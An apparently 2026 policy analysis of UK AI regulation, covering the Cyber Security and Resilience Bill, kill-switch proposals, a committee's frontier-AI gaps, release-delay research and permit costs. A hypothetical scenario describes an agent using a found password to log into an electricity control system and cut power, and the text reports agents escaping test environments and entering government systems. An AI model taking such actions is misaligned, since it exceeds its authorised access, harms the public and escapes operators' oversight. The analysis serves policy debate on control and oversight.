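The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not written as an AI law, updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 (the NIS regulations). These require large electricity companies, water companies and other operators of essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. Twelve regulators enforce them, each in its own field, according to ADS's *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*.

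The bill would extend the rules to more businesses, including data centres. According to Travers Smith's briefing *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the definition of a data centre covers both the building that houses the computers and the equipment that supplies power, cooling and security. If a company trained a model in a British data centre, the operator would have to keep the building's systems secure, but nobody would need permission for the training run.

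Ministers made two large additions to the bill while it was in the Lords. The first, in August, dealt with risky technology suppliers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that a senior minister could order a company in a critical sector to stop buying from a particular vendor, restrict its use of the vendor's products, or disable or remove those already installed. Britain had used similar powers against Huawei's equipment in its 5G networks. The new powers would cover energy, water, transport, health, data centres and digital infrastructure, and would be more secretive. The government would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the order, but not the vendor, and would not have to send the vendor a copy.

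In *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*, Townsend (2026) linked these amendments to the growing number of attacks through suppliers. The amendments do not single out AI, but an AI developer is a technology vendor, so a minister could presumably use them against a model that threatened national security.

The second addition was the AI clause, which ministers tabled on 19 October. On 12 October, Narayan had said that the government was still considering how the bill could protect essential services against AI cyberattacks and loss of control, which means a system escaping human oversight. It was looking at how operators might report near misses and how officials could learn from AI incidents. The clause's stated purpose is to let the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's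 *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

That description suggests a power to investigate accidents, but Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave a much more alarming account. In Smith's reading, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models, and politicians could impose sanctions on any company that refused.

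Both descriptions could be right, because a clause can have a modest purpose and still give ministers wide powers, with the limits left to secondary legislation. Telecompaper reported that this legislation would follow, along with a consultation with industry. The consultation is especially important because it comes before the rules that will turn a general power into specific duties. A week before the amendment, the Cabinet Office said ministers would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

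The Commons had finished its main work on the bill by 17 June, the date of the Lords version listed on UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. MPs would still have to agree to the Lords' additions, and ADS expects the provisions to take effect in phases rather than all at royal assent. The consultation and the detailed rules were still to come when ministers tabled the clause, so it almost certainly imposed no duties on any AI developer in October or November.

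### How an American developer could be covered

A regulator would most likely bring an AI developer under the bill by naming it as a critical supplier. The bill as first introduced in November 2025 allows this if the supplier deals directly with a regulated business and a failure of the supplier's systems could disrupt an essential service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. Smith gives the example of an energy company or data centre that uses an AI model, and thinks both the model and its developer could fall within the bill's scope.

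The supplier does not have to be British or large. In February Narayan told the MPs examining the bill that size was an imperfect proxy for risk and that the critical supplier provisions could cover smaller providers (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). This approach is quite different from the compute thresholds in the American bills. A small model that helps run a power station could be covered, while the most powerful model might not be if only consumers used it.

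This is consistent with the 2023 white paper, which held that AI's risks depend mainly on where people use it. The government has now extended that idea up the supply chain, from the business using a model towards the company that made it.

It is less clear how far up the supply chain the law could reach. Many businesses buy their AI from a software firm that has built a product on someone else's model, so the software firm is the direct supplier and the model's developer is one step removed. Smith thinks that developers of open-weight models could be covered too, but a laboratory that publishes its weights may not know that a British energy company has downloaded them. It would be hard to call that laboratory a supplier under the original wording, and the regulations may have to settle the point.

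The 2018 rules already cover some online services, including cloud computing, and a company that sells access to a model over the internet is somewhat like a cloud provider. If the law treated it as one, a large developer could have duties of its own even if no regulator named it as a critical supplier.

### An agent goes wrong on the electricity network

Suppose a British electricity distributor uses an agent built on an American company's model to draft maintenance plans for engineers to approve. One night the agent finds a password in an old file, logs in to the control system and carries out an unapproved plan, cutting power to forty thousand homes for two hours.

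No British official had to approve the model before the American company trained it or the distributor connected it to anything. But the distributor was already responsible for securing its own systems, and it failed to do so when it left a working password where an agent could find it. It is also responsible for the first response, and can disconnect the agent without waiting for an order.

Under the bill as introduced, the company must then send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a full report within 72 hours. These deadlines are strict, but they start only when somebody notices the incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that reporting rules would have to come with proper monitoring of agents as they run. Baker gave the example of an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that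 took months to be detected and disclosed. An agent that copied customer records without causing an obvious failure, such as a power cut, might also go unnoticed for months.

| Situation | Who acts | What they could do | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The power goes off | The distributor | Disconnect the agent and report the incident | The 2018 rules, with tighter deadlines under the bill |
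| The distributor's security looks poor | The energy regulator | Investigate the distributor, order improvements and fine it | The 2018 rules, with larger fines under the bill |
| Many essential services depend on the developer | A regulator | Name the developer as a critical supplier | The bill, with the supplier's duties left to secondary legislation |
| The agent threatens national security | A senior minister | Order the distributor to restrict, disable or remove it | The August amendments |
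| Nobody can explain the agent's behaviour | The government | Inspect the developer and make it test the model | The October clause on Smith's reading, once detailed rules exist |

The minister's power to have the agent removed looks the strongest, but it might not apply. Baroness Lloyd's August amendments refer to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). One two-hour power cut caused by a careless setup would probably not qualify. The case for removal would be much stronger if ten other networks used the same agent and the developer couldn't say why it had ignored its instructions. The developer might then lose its British energy customers without being told why, because the government could also forbid a company to discuss the order it had received, Martin reports.

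The October clause would be most useful for finding the cause. The distributor can hand over its own records, but it can't see how the developer trained the model or whether other customers have had the same problem. An investigator with access to the developer could try to reproduce the failure. According to Telecompaper, the amendment package also limits sharing information abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The United States, the developer's home country, belongs to the alliance, so British officials could still exchange information with its government.

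The developer might refuse to cooperate. The bill as introduced sets the maximum fine for serious breaches by the businesses it regulates at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the same scale applied to a developer with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum would be £800 million. A company with a London office and many British customers would have a lot to lose by refusing to pay, but a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away and has no British business could probably ignore the fine. An order to the distributor to delete the model would work better against that laboratory.

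If an engineer had seen the agent logging in and stopped it before the power went out, the distributor might not have had to report the incident under the 2018 rules, which cover incidents that actually disrupt the service. The bill extends the duty to some incidents that could have done serious harm. Narayan's list of 12 October also included near misses like this, and regulators would learn more from them than from waiting for power cuts. But agents make small mistakes all the time, and the regulator would receive too many reports to handle if every blocked action counted as a near miss.

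Under these powers, the developer could still sell the model to everyone else in Britain during the investigation and start training its successor. The bill does not require a licence to train or release a model. It combines notification with a power to stop essential services from using a model, and the October clause may add compulsory testing.

A stronger stop power had been proposed in the Commons that summer. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have given ministers "last-resort" powers for AI emergencies, and it mentioned systems that escape human oversight and "superintelligent AI". Campaigners called it the kill switch amendment. Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta was still asking for kill switches in October. A kill switch is meant to end an incident, whereas the government's clause is mostly about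 learning from one. In the electricity case the distributor could shut the agent down itself, so a kill switch would matter more for an agent that had copied itself to computers the distributor doesn't control.

### The complaint about timing

Smith accepted that AI carries real risks and that the government has a role in reducing them, but objected that ministers had tabled the clause "quietly", at the last stage where the Lords could make substantial changes. Smith expected the only real chance for either House to examine it to come on Monday 26 October, a week after it appeared.

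Ministers told both Houses on 12 October that they might use the bill for this purpose, but the wording was not available until 19 October. The MPs who examined the bill in committee in February never saw the clause, and a week is very little time to scrutinise a power that could reach companies in other countries.

The government argues, in effect, that AI is advancing too fast to wait for another bill and that the details will get proper scrutiny later. It has a point about the wait, since Parliament passes few cyber security laws and the next suitable one might be years away. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation as a whole, so the later scrutiny is a weak substitute. Industry will be consulted, but an MP who dislikes one definition won't be able to change it. The definitions matter most here. Baker told Muncaster that a reporting scheme would succeed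 or fail on which organisations it covers, what counts as "frontier" and what counts as an incident.

Smith also worried that new rules would make developers slower to launch in Britain, which depends on American and Chinese models, partly for its cyber defence. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These figures support the argument only modestly. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so something else must have caused its delays, and the EU's rate is only four percentage points higher even though it has an AI Act.

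AISI may have more to lose than British customers if ministers use the clause to force an American laboratory to give them access after an accident. The laboratory could legally retaliate by declining to show AISI its next model.

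## November and December 2026: MPs ask for a frontier AI law and ministers refuse

Fear of losing access to American models became the government's main reason for refusing a frontier AI law. On 18 November 2026, a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework and called for legislation. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a law to slow frontier AI and a legal duty to test models before release.

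### The requests in September

Ministers had already rejected a narrower proposal. In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, and to shut down data centres when national security was at risk. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that he proposed the powers as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and called them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system. A data centre usually serves many customers, so ministers who closed one to stop a single agent might also cut off a bank or a hospital.

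The Cabinet Office replied on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. The proposal could still go forward in Parliament but was unlikely to become law without the government's support, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought a switch would do little to protect anyone, because superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway.

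The government's objection is sound for a model running on foreign servers, which could attack a British hospital over the internet even if nobody in Britain could log in to it. The objection is much weaker for a copy running in a British data centre, because closing the data centre would stop that copy. In August, ministers had asked for the power to make companies in critical sectors remove a risky supplier's products, so they had already accepted the principle of switching something off in Britain.

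Three days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, made a wider request in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report was mostly about harms that AI already causes, such as sexualised deepfakes, biased profiling of prisoners and face recognition without consent. The committee found that powerful developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses using their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot a risk. It called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body with statutory powers. Its reasoning conflicts with the 2023 white paper's reliance on existing regulators.

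The government did not rule out legislation at that point. A spokesperson said ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" and that any new measures would be based on evidence and address identified risks. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), which carried the statement, also reported that OpenAI supported binding UK requirements for the few organisations developing the most capable models.

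### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, formerly the Business and Trade Committee, had been hearing evidence on AI since the spring. It opened a longer inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. MPs put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The chair, Liam Byrne, said afterwards that Parliament could not allow companies the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

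Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members, including Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party.

The committee argues that a safety law would help Britain get more use out of AI. People will not adopt technology they distrust, it says, and the recent incidents in which agents escaped from test environments and got into government systems have damaged trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and puts the top of that range at £38 billion of extra output a year, which implies about £12 billion at the bottom. The argument about trust is plausible, but the OECD's figures are estimates of what AI might add to the economy, and nobody knows how much of that depends on a safety law.

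Closing the gaps would require very different kinds of law. The table's second column gives an obvious way to close each gap, and the third gives the type of instrument that would result.

| Gap | What a law could do | Type of instrument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Set the level of risk at which duties begin | None on its own |
| Statutory powers for model access | Make developers hand over models for testing | Mandatory testing |
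| Independent verification of safety claims | Have outsiders check what a company says about its model | Mandatory testing |
| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Set security standards for work inside the company | A safety standard, or a development licence if the company must wait for approval |
| Safety evidence before release | Require a safety case before launch | A deployment licence if an official must accept the evidence |
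| Mandatory incident reporting | Set deadlines for telling the authorities | Notification |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Let officials order a model off the market | Stop power |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Add conditions for publishing a model's weights | A deployment licence if publication needs consent |
| Liability and redress | Help injured people to claim compensation | None, since it works after the harm |
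| Protection for whistleblowers | Protect staff who report dangers | None |

The committee points out that a voluntary access arrangement guarantees very little. AISI may not see a model before its release, a company may not disclose an incident, and nobody has to act "when public and company safety assessments differ". The last gap is the most serious, because the developer decides when to launch. A legal power of access would also need to be specific, because a company could comply with a loosely worded law by giving testers two days with a weaker version of the model.

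The gap on training and internal deployment is the most relevant to the summer's escapes and the hardest for Parliament to close. The committee concedes that companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could require secure containment at a laboratory in London, but it can't send inspectors to California unless a company there lets them in, perhaps as a condition of selling its products in Britain.

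Requiring evidence before release would move the burden of proof from AISI to the company. The first gap matters here too, because a company can't show that a risk is acceptable until somebody has defined acceptable risk. The committee wants the government to set that definition and answer to Parliament for it.

A power to halt deployment would let officials order a company to stop offering a model in Britain, or perhaps to offer it only to certain customers. Such an order would come too late for open-weight models, because people would already have copies. The committee says that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. The case for requiring consent in advance is therefore stronger for publishing weights than for any other kind of release.

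Protection for whistleblowers would be less burdensome, and a company seems unlikely to withdraw a product over it. It would also help outsiders learn what happens inside laboratories, as the October hearing showed. British employment law would protect a researcher at Google DeepMind in London much better than one in San Francisco.

### Whether this adds up to a licence

If Parliament closed all ten gaps, it would still not have created a development licence. The committee wants controls on training, but these can be standards that a company has to meet. A company planning a large training run might have to secure its computers and contain its agents, but it could start when it chose, without applying for permission.

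It is less clear whether a developer would need a licence to release a model. The developer would have to produce evidence, outsiders would check it, and officials could halt the model. Suppose a company files its evidence on 1 March for a launch on 1 April, and the officials are still reading it on 31 March. If the law only requires the company to file and allows officials to halt the model, the model goes on sale the next day. If the law forbids release until somebody accepts the evidence, the company has to wait, so it needs a deployment licence even if it is called something else. The committee's phrase, "safety-proof evidence before release", could describe either law.

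A frontier AI law would need a body to enforce it, and the committee stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". The committee also wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and access to talent that AISI depends on, which is a good reason to give enforcement to a separate body. But if AISI passes its findings to that regulator, a company that now shares its models freely has a reason to become more careful about sharing them. If AISI keeps its findings to itself, the regulator has to repeat the tests, probably with staff recruited from AISI.

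The committee suggested that Britain might need five approaches together rather than a single statute: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm could be the most far-reaching of these, although developers would not need permission under it. A developer would decide how to prevent harm and would be held responsible if it failed. That suits a fast-changing technology, but it does little about a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage.

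### A week of warnings

Andy Burnham, the prime minister, appeared before the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the other committees, on 30 November. Byrne asked how he would protect the country from AI that was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. Burnham answered by reading from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. AISI wrote that companies were now "using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though how far it would go was highly uncertain. Burnham called the hearing the start of a new conversation about AI, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

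The prime minister called on nations to agree urgently that humans always keep control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek what ministers call a Manchester Compact on AI safety, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before those talks finish (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

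On Saturday 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before selling them. She compared this with the safety assessments of aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to apply to open-weight models too. Metreweli also contrasted the more than £2 trillion that the world spends on AI each year with AISI's annual budget of £80 million. The first figure is more than 25,000 times the second, but much of it pays for chips and buildings, which AISI does not need to test.

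Her speech is slightly ambiguous about whether she wanted a law. Business Quarter wrote that she proposed making independent evaluation an established requirement. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, wrote that she wanted testing before release to become the norm, which could happen without a statute. But her comparisons with aircraft makers and drug companies point towards a law, because those companies must have their products assessed.

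### The refusal on 6 December

Reynolds answered the next morning on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. On the same programme Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said that AI training should pause. Corbett reported that Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, and that no single country could pass such a law. Reynolds also thought that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, according to Financial Times reporting that Constantin cites. Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so the formal response to Byrne's committee was not due until mid-January.

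The refusal is hard to reconcile with Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules. It is consistent with the September statement, but the reasoning has changed. In September the question was whether existing rules were good enough, and ministers said they would follow the evidence, so more escapes or worse test results could have persuaded them. In December Reynolds objected that Britain might lose access to models if it passed a law, and further evidence of danger does not address that objection. It may even strengthen his case, because he also argued that Britain needs the most capable models to defend itself. Constantin noted that AISI had just found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

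### The argument about access

Reynolds's case, with an addition from his officials, goes like this:

1. American and Chinese companies develop nearly all frontier models, and they do it outside Britain. A British law cannot slow them down.
2. If Britain required something of these companies before release, they might launch late in Britain or stay away.
3. British businesses and public bodies would then lose the best tools, including the ones they need for cyber defence.
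4. AISI might lose its early sight of new models too. Officials fear that a new regulator would have this effect, the Guardian reported, according to Constantin.

The first point is mostly right, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had made a stranger version of it at Labour's conference in the autumn. He said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) put this to lawyers in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was overstating the position. Copyright law does not ban development, though a developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the owners.

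Copyright law shows how little a British rule on training can achieve. Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but had to drop that part of the claim because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. A company could avoid a British development licence in the same way, by training its model in Texas.

A testing duty could still be useful, and Reynolds seems to have confused two proposals. Tallinn wanted to slow AI down, which Britain plainly cannot do alone. Byrne's committee had the smaller aim of finding out whether the models that British people use are safe. Reynolds said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to British customers, so there are companies to regulate. His government had also tabled a clause in October that, on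 Smith's reading, would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Most product law works this way. For example, a car built in Japan has to meet British safety rules before a British dealer can sell it. Parliament could likewise require testing, safety evidence or incident reports from a developer with no British laboratory. This approach would not cover models that a company uses only internally, or models offered as free downloads by a publisher with no British business.

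Byrne's answer establishes that Parliament could pass such a law. It does not refute Reynolds's second point, because a company that dislikes the terms can still decline to sell. How likely that is depends partly on what the company would lose. If a model stays on sale for 180 days before its successor replaces it, and a British test takes 30 days, a company that waits for the test loses 30 days of British sales, and one that refuses loses all 180. Waiting is therefore better unless complying costs more than 150 days of British revenue. There would be no wait if the test took place before the American launch, which is when AISI tends to test now.

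If officials can refuse approval, the company risks losing the full 180 days even after doing the work, and it might worry that other governments would copy the British rule. The threat to withhold is therefore more credible against a deployment licence that officials can refuse than against a short, predictable test.

### What 375 earlier releases show

The best available evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study that Smith cited in October. The study covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI's researchers checked whether each one reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

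The headline rates of 7% for the UK and 11% for the EU amount to about 26 and 41 delayed or withheld releases. Together these roughly match the 68 cases in the dataset, so a model held back from both markets apparently counts twice. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82%) mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

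This supports Reynolds on one basic point, that companies have sometimes kept models out of markets, including Britain, for legal reasons. If the 82% applies to Britain on its own, regulation was the main reason in about 22 cases, or nearly 6% of all the releases. Meta was responsible for a disproportionate share, delaying or withholding about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU.

The details are less helpful to Reynolds, who spoke of losing "access to the frontier models". The researchers found that British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. EU users did once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although developers there could connect their own software to it from the first day. Delays have also generally become rarer, and the researchers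 found no publicly released model that arrived late in either market in the first five months of 2026.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than those that handle only text. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays, which the researchers attributed to tougher enforcement and slower guidance. That suggests a regulator's conduct can matter as much as the wording of the statute, since a company can plan around a strict rule if it knows what the rule means.

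The researchers also found a threat to access unrelated to British law. In 2026, companies offered several models, including Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and the widely available Fable. The researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to access in Europe than regulation. If so, Britain could lose access to a model because of a US government decision even if it passed no new AI laws.

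### What the study cannot settle

No country in the dataset had imposed the duty that Reynolds rejected, so the study can't measure its effect. Data protection law is an imperfect substitute, because a company that trained on personal data may find out years later that it broke the law, and it can't easily remove the data. A testing duty is much easier to satisfy, at least when the company only has to submit the model. But it could be worse for a company than data protection law if a bad result blocked the launch, and past delays don't show how companies would respond to that.

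The method also cannot detect a delay when a rule makes a company postpone its launch everywhere, because it compares Britain and the EU with the United States. A duty to test could have this effect if developers finished the British tests before launching anywhere. British customers would then be no further behind the Americans, although everyone would get the model later.

The percentages also give every release the same weight, so losing a minor variant for a week counts as much as losing a leading model for good. A 7% rate could be trivial or serious depending on which models it includes, which makes the result about the top-ranked model more useful. The data exclude Chinese developers and American ones outside the four, so the study offers little guidance on how a Chinese laboratory would respond to a British rule.

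It doesn't cover AISI's early access either, because it records when the public got a model, not when the testers did. The officials may well be right that companies share more with a friendly institute than with an official who could block a launch, but their judgment is the only support for that part of the argument. On the other side, OpenAI had asked for binding British rules in September, which would be odd if it meant to leave once they arrived. But a company can support rules in general and still object to the ones it gets, so this is fairly weak evidence too.

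There will probably be better evidence from the EU soon. The researchers found no strong sign that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release, but its provisions on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period they studied, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. If companies keep releasing the leading models in the EU on the same day as in the United States, ministers will find it harder to argue that a modest British duty would keep those models out of the UK.

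## What different rules would mean for AI companies

How a company would react to a new law depends on where it trains its models and where it sells them. Take Larch, an imaginary developer with its headquarters in California and a research office in London. It wants to train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which would take

6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

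That is three times the threshold in California's SB 53 and thirty times the starting threshold in the Sanders and Casar permit bill. Suppose Larch has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training would take

3 × 10^26 / (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 7.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 87 days. If each chip costs $2 an hour, the computing costs $4.8 million a day and about $417 million in all. The speed and price are assumptions, but they are realistic enough to show which rules would be expensive.

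### Larch under four sets of rules

The four cases differ as follows:

- Current rules: those of December 2026, with voluntary testing in both countries and disclosure laws in some US states.
- US permit: the Sanders and Casar bill is law and its pause has ended, but Britain has no frontier AI law.
- UK duty: a new British regulator must have 30 days to test a model before it goes on sale in Britain, but can't refuse it because of the results. The US has no permit system.
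- Both: the US permit and the UK duty apply, and each country accepts the other's test results.

The US permit would probably cover training as well as release. Stan reported that companies would need a charter from the new department both to build advanced AI and to sell it. This is better evidence that the permit would cover development than the requirement to submit plans. The pause would last at least until the department was fully staffed, so Larch might have to wait a long time before it could apply.

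| Step | Current rules | US permit | UK duty | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Only Larch | The US department | Only Larch | The US department |
| Internal deployment | Only Larch | Probably the US department, through the charter | Only Larch, unless the duty covers use by London staff | Probably the US department, and perhaps the UK regulator in London |
| Outside testing | Larch can refuse to be tested | The US department can withhold approval if Larch refuses | The UK regulator can block British sales if Larch refuses | Either authority, but one set of tests can satisfy both |
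| Release | Only Larch | The US department | The UK regulator, in Britain only and until the test ends | The US department, and the UK regulator in Britain until it has the results |
| Serious incident | Only Larch, unless a court intervenes | Presumably the US department, by suspending the charter | Only Larch, unless a court intervenes | Presumably the US department |

Under current rules, Larch's own safety policy is the main thing that could stop the training run. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, found that of twelve companies' policies, seven set conditions for halting development and eight for halting deployment. California could fine Larch for breaking its policy, but Larch wrote the policy's terms. The UK duty would not affect the training run, because it applies to sales in Britain and the chips are in America.

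Internal deployment is harder to classify. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but gives officials no power to stop that use. The Sanders and Casar bill requires final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call, so the department might have to control internal use through conditions in the charter. Under the UK duty, if researchers in Larch's London office use the new model over the internet before its release, a British court might have to decide whether Larch has deployed it in Britain.

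The US permit would affect British customers even if Britain had no law of its own. Larch would be selling the model from California, so it probably couldn't launch in London while it waited for US approval. The UK duty has no comparable effect on Americans, because if Larch disliked the duty, it could launch everywhere else first and in Britain later.

Suppose that three months after the launch, a customer's agent breaks out of its test environment and copies files from companies in both countries. Larch has 15 days to tell California, and New York's RAISE Act will give it 72 hours from January 2027. Under a US permit, the department could presumably suspend Larch's charter, which would also cut off British users because they reach the model through Larch's servers. The UK duty would be of little use by then, because it only lets the regulator look at the model before sale. Parliament would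 have to add a power to stop a model that caused trouble later.

### Accepting each other's tests

If both countries require tests, accepting each other's results may not save companies much time. Suppose the American review takes 60 days and the British one takes 30. Larch waits 90 days if the reviews happen one after the other, but only 60 if they happen at the same time. If Britain accepts the American results, Larch still waits 60 days. The agreement would save staff time and computing, but it would shorten the wait only if the tests couldn't overlap, for example because the US government had barred foreign testers from seeing the model, as it did for a while in 2026.

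American and British medicines regulators already accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself whether a medicine can go on sale. Under a similar AI agreement, the two countries could accept each other's test results and still make their own decisions, which would matter if the two governments tolerated different levels of risk. Their AI institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, so they have some experience of working together.

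Agreements to accept another country's tests depend on trust. Aviation regulators around the world relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator insisted on its own checks before letting the plane fly again. Britain would take a similar risk if it accepted tests from an American agency under political pressure to get AI models released quickly.

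The NSA's benchmark for cyber ability is classified, so British officials might receive a score without being able to examine the test. The two countries would also have to be sure they were discussing the same version of the model with the same safeguards, because Larch might change both in the week before launch.

### The price of compliance

Good figures on compliance costs are scarce. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that complying with its planned rules for high-risk AI would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system selling for about €170,000, or roughly 4% of the price, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The Commission made these forecasts for products such as recruitment software, before it had any experience of enforcing the rules. They are of almost no use for estimating the compliance costs of a $417 million training run.

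Waiting for a permit would probably cost Larch much more than the paperwork. Fifty compliance staff at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, about as much as leaving its chips idle for four days. A 60-day wait for permission to train would cost $288 million if the chips sat idle throughout. Larch could avoid most of this by applying early or using the chips to serve existing customers, but only if it knew roughly when the decision would come. A firm deadline for the decision could therefore be worth more to Larch than a shorter application form.

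The best evidence on how a permit office might work comes from other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, electricity, health records and other sensitive areas, then outlines four ways to make AI companies protect their systems better.

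| Approach | Who has to take part | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | Companies that want the government's business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Companies that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

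Government-enforced standards would be close to a licence. A developer would register its model, receive a risk tier and submit a security plan for review, approval and inspection. Officials could suspend its operations if it broke the rules. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to offer the best protection against theft by foreign governments. They also warn that strict requirements could keep smaller firms out of the market and help competitors abroad.

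The rankings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to tell which approaches worked best, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI laboratories. Their case studies are more useful for showing how such systems fail.

The most common failure is a shortage of staff. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, couldn't keep up with applications, and some agencies used services it had not authorised. The office that protects American health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and data breaches rose. An AI permit office with the same problem would either delay safe models or approve applications without reading them properly. Congress could reduce this risk by tying the office's funding to the number of applications, perhaps through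 fees.

A permit is also only as reliable as the tests behind it. Independent evaluations of the scanning tools used to certify card-payment systems found that some tools missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. This suggests that a permit law should fund outside checks of the evaluators' methods, for instance by giving evaluators a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it.

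Rules can also go out of date. The Department of Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than a decade, and some of the companies it covered no longer found the standards relevant. In AI, a condition could become useless within a year. A permit law could require the regulator to review permit conditions every six months, but a company would need to know which version applied to a training run already under way. A new condition imposed on day 80 of an 87-day run could be ruinous for Larch.

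The US electricity industry's experience suggests that Britain's voluntary system may not be enough to make AI companies follow the rules. The industry's standards body relied on voluntary compliance for years, but some companies didn't fully comply. The body itself asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress made it possible to penalise violators.

### Would training move to Britain?

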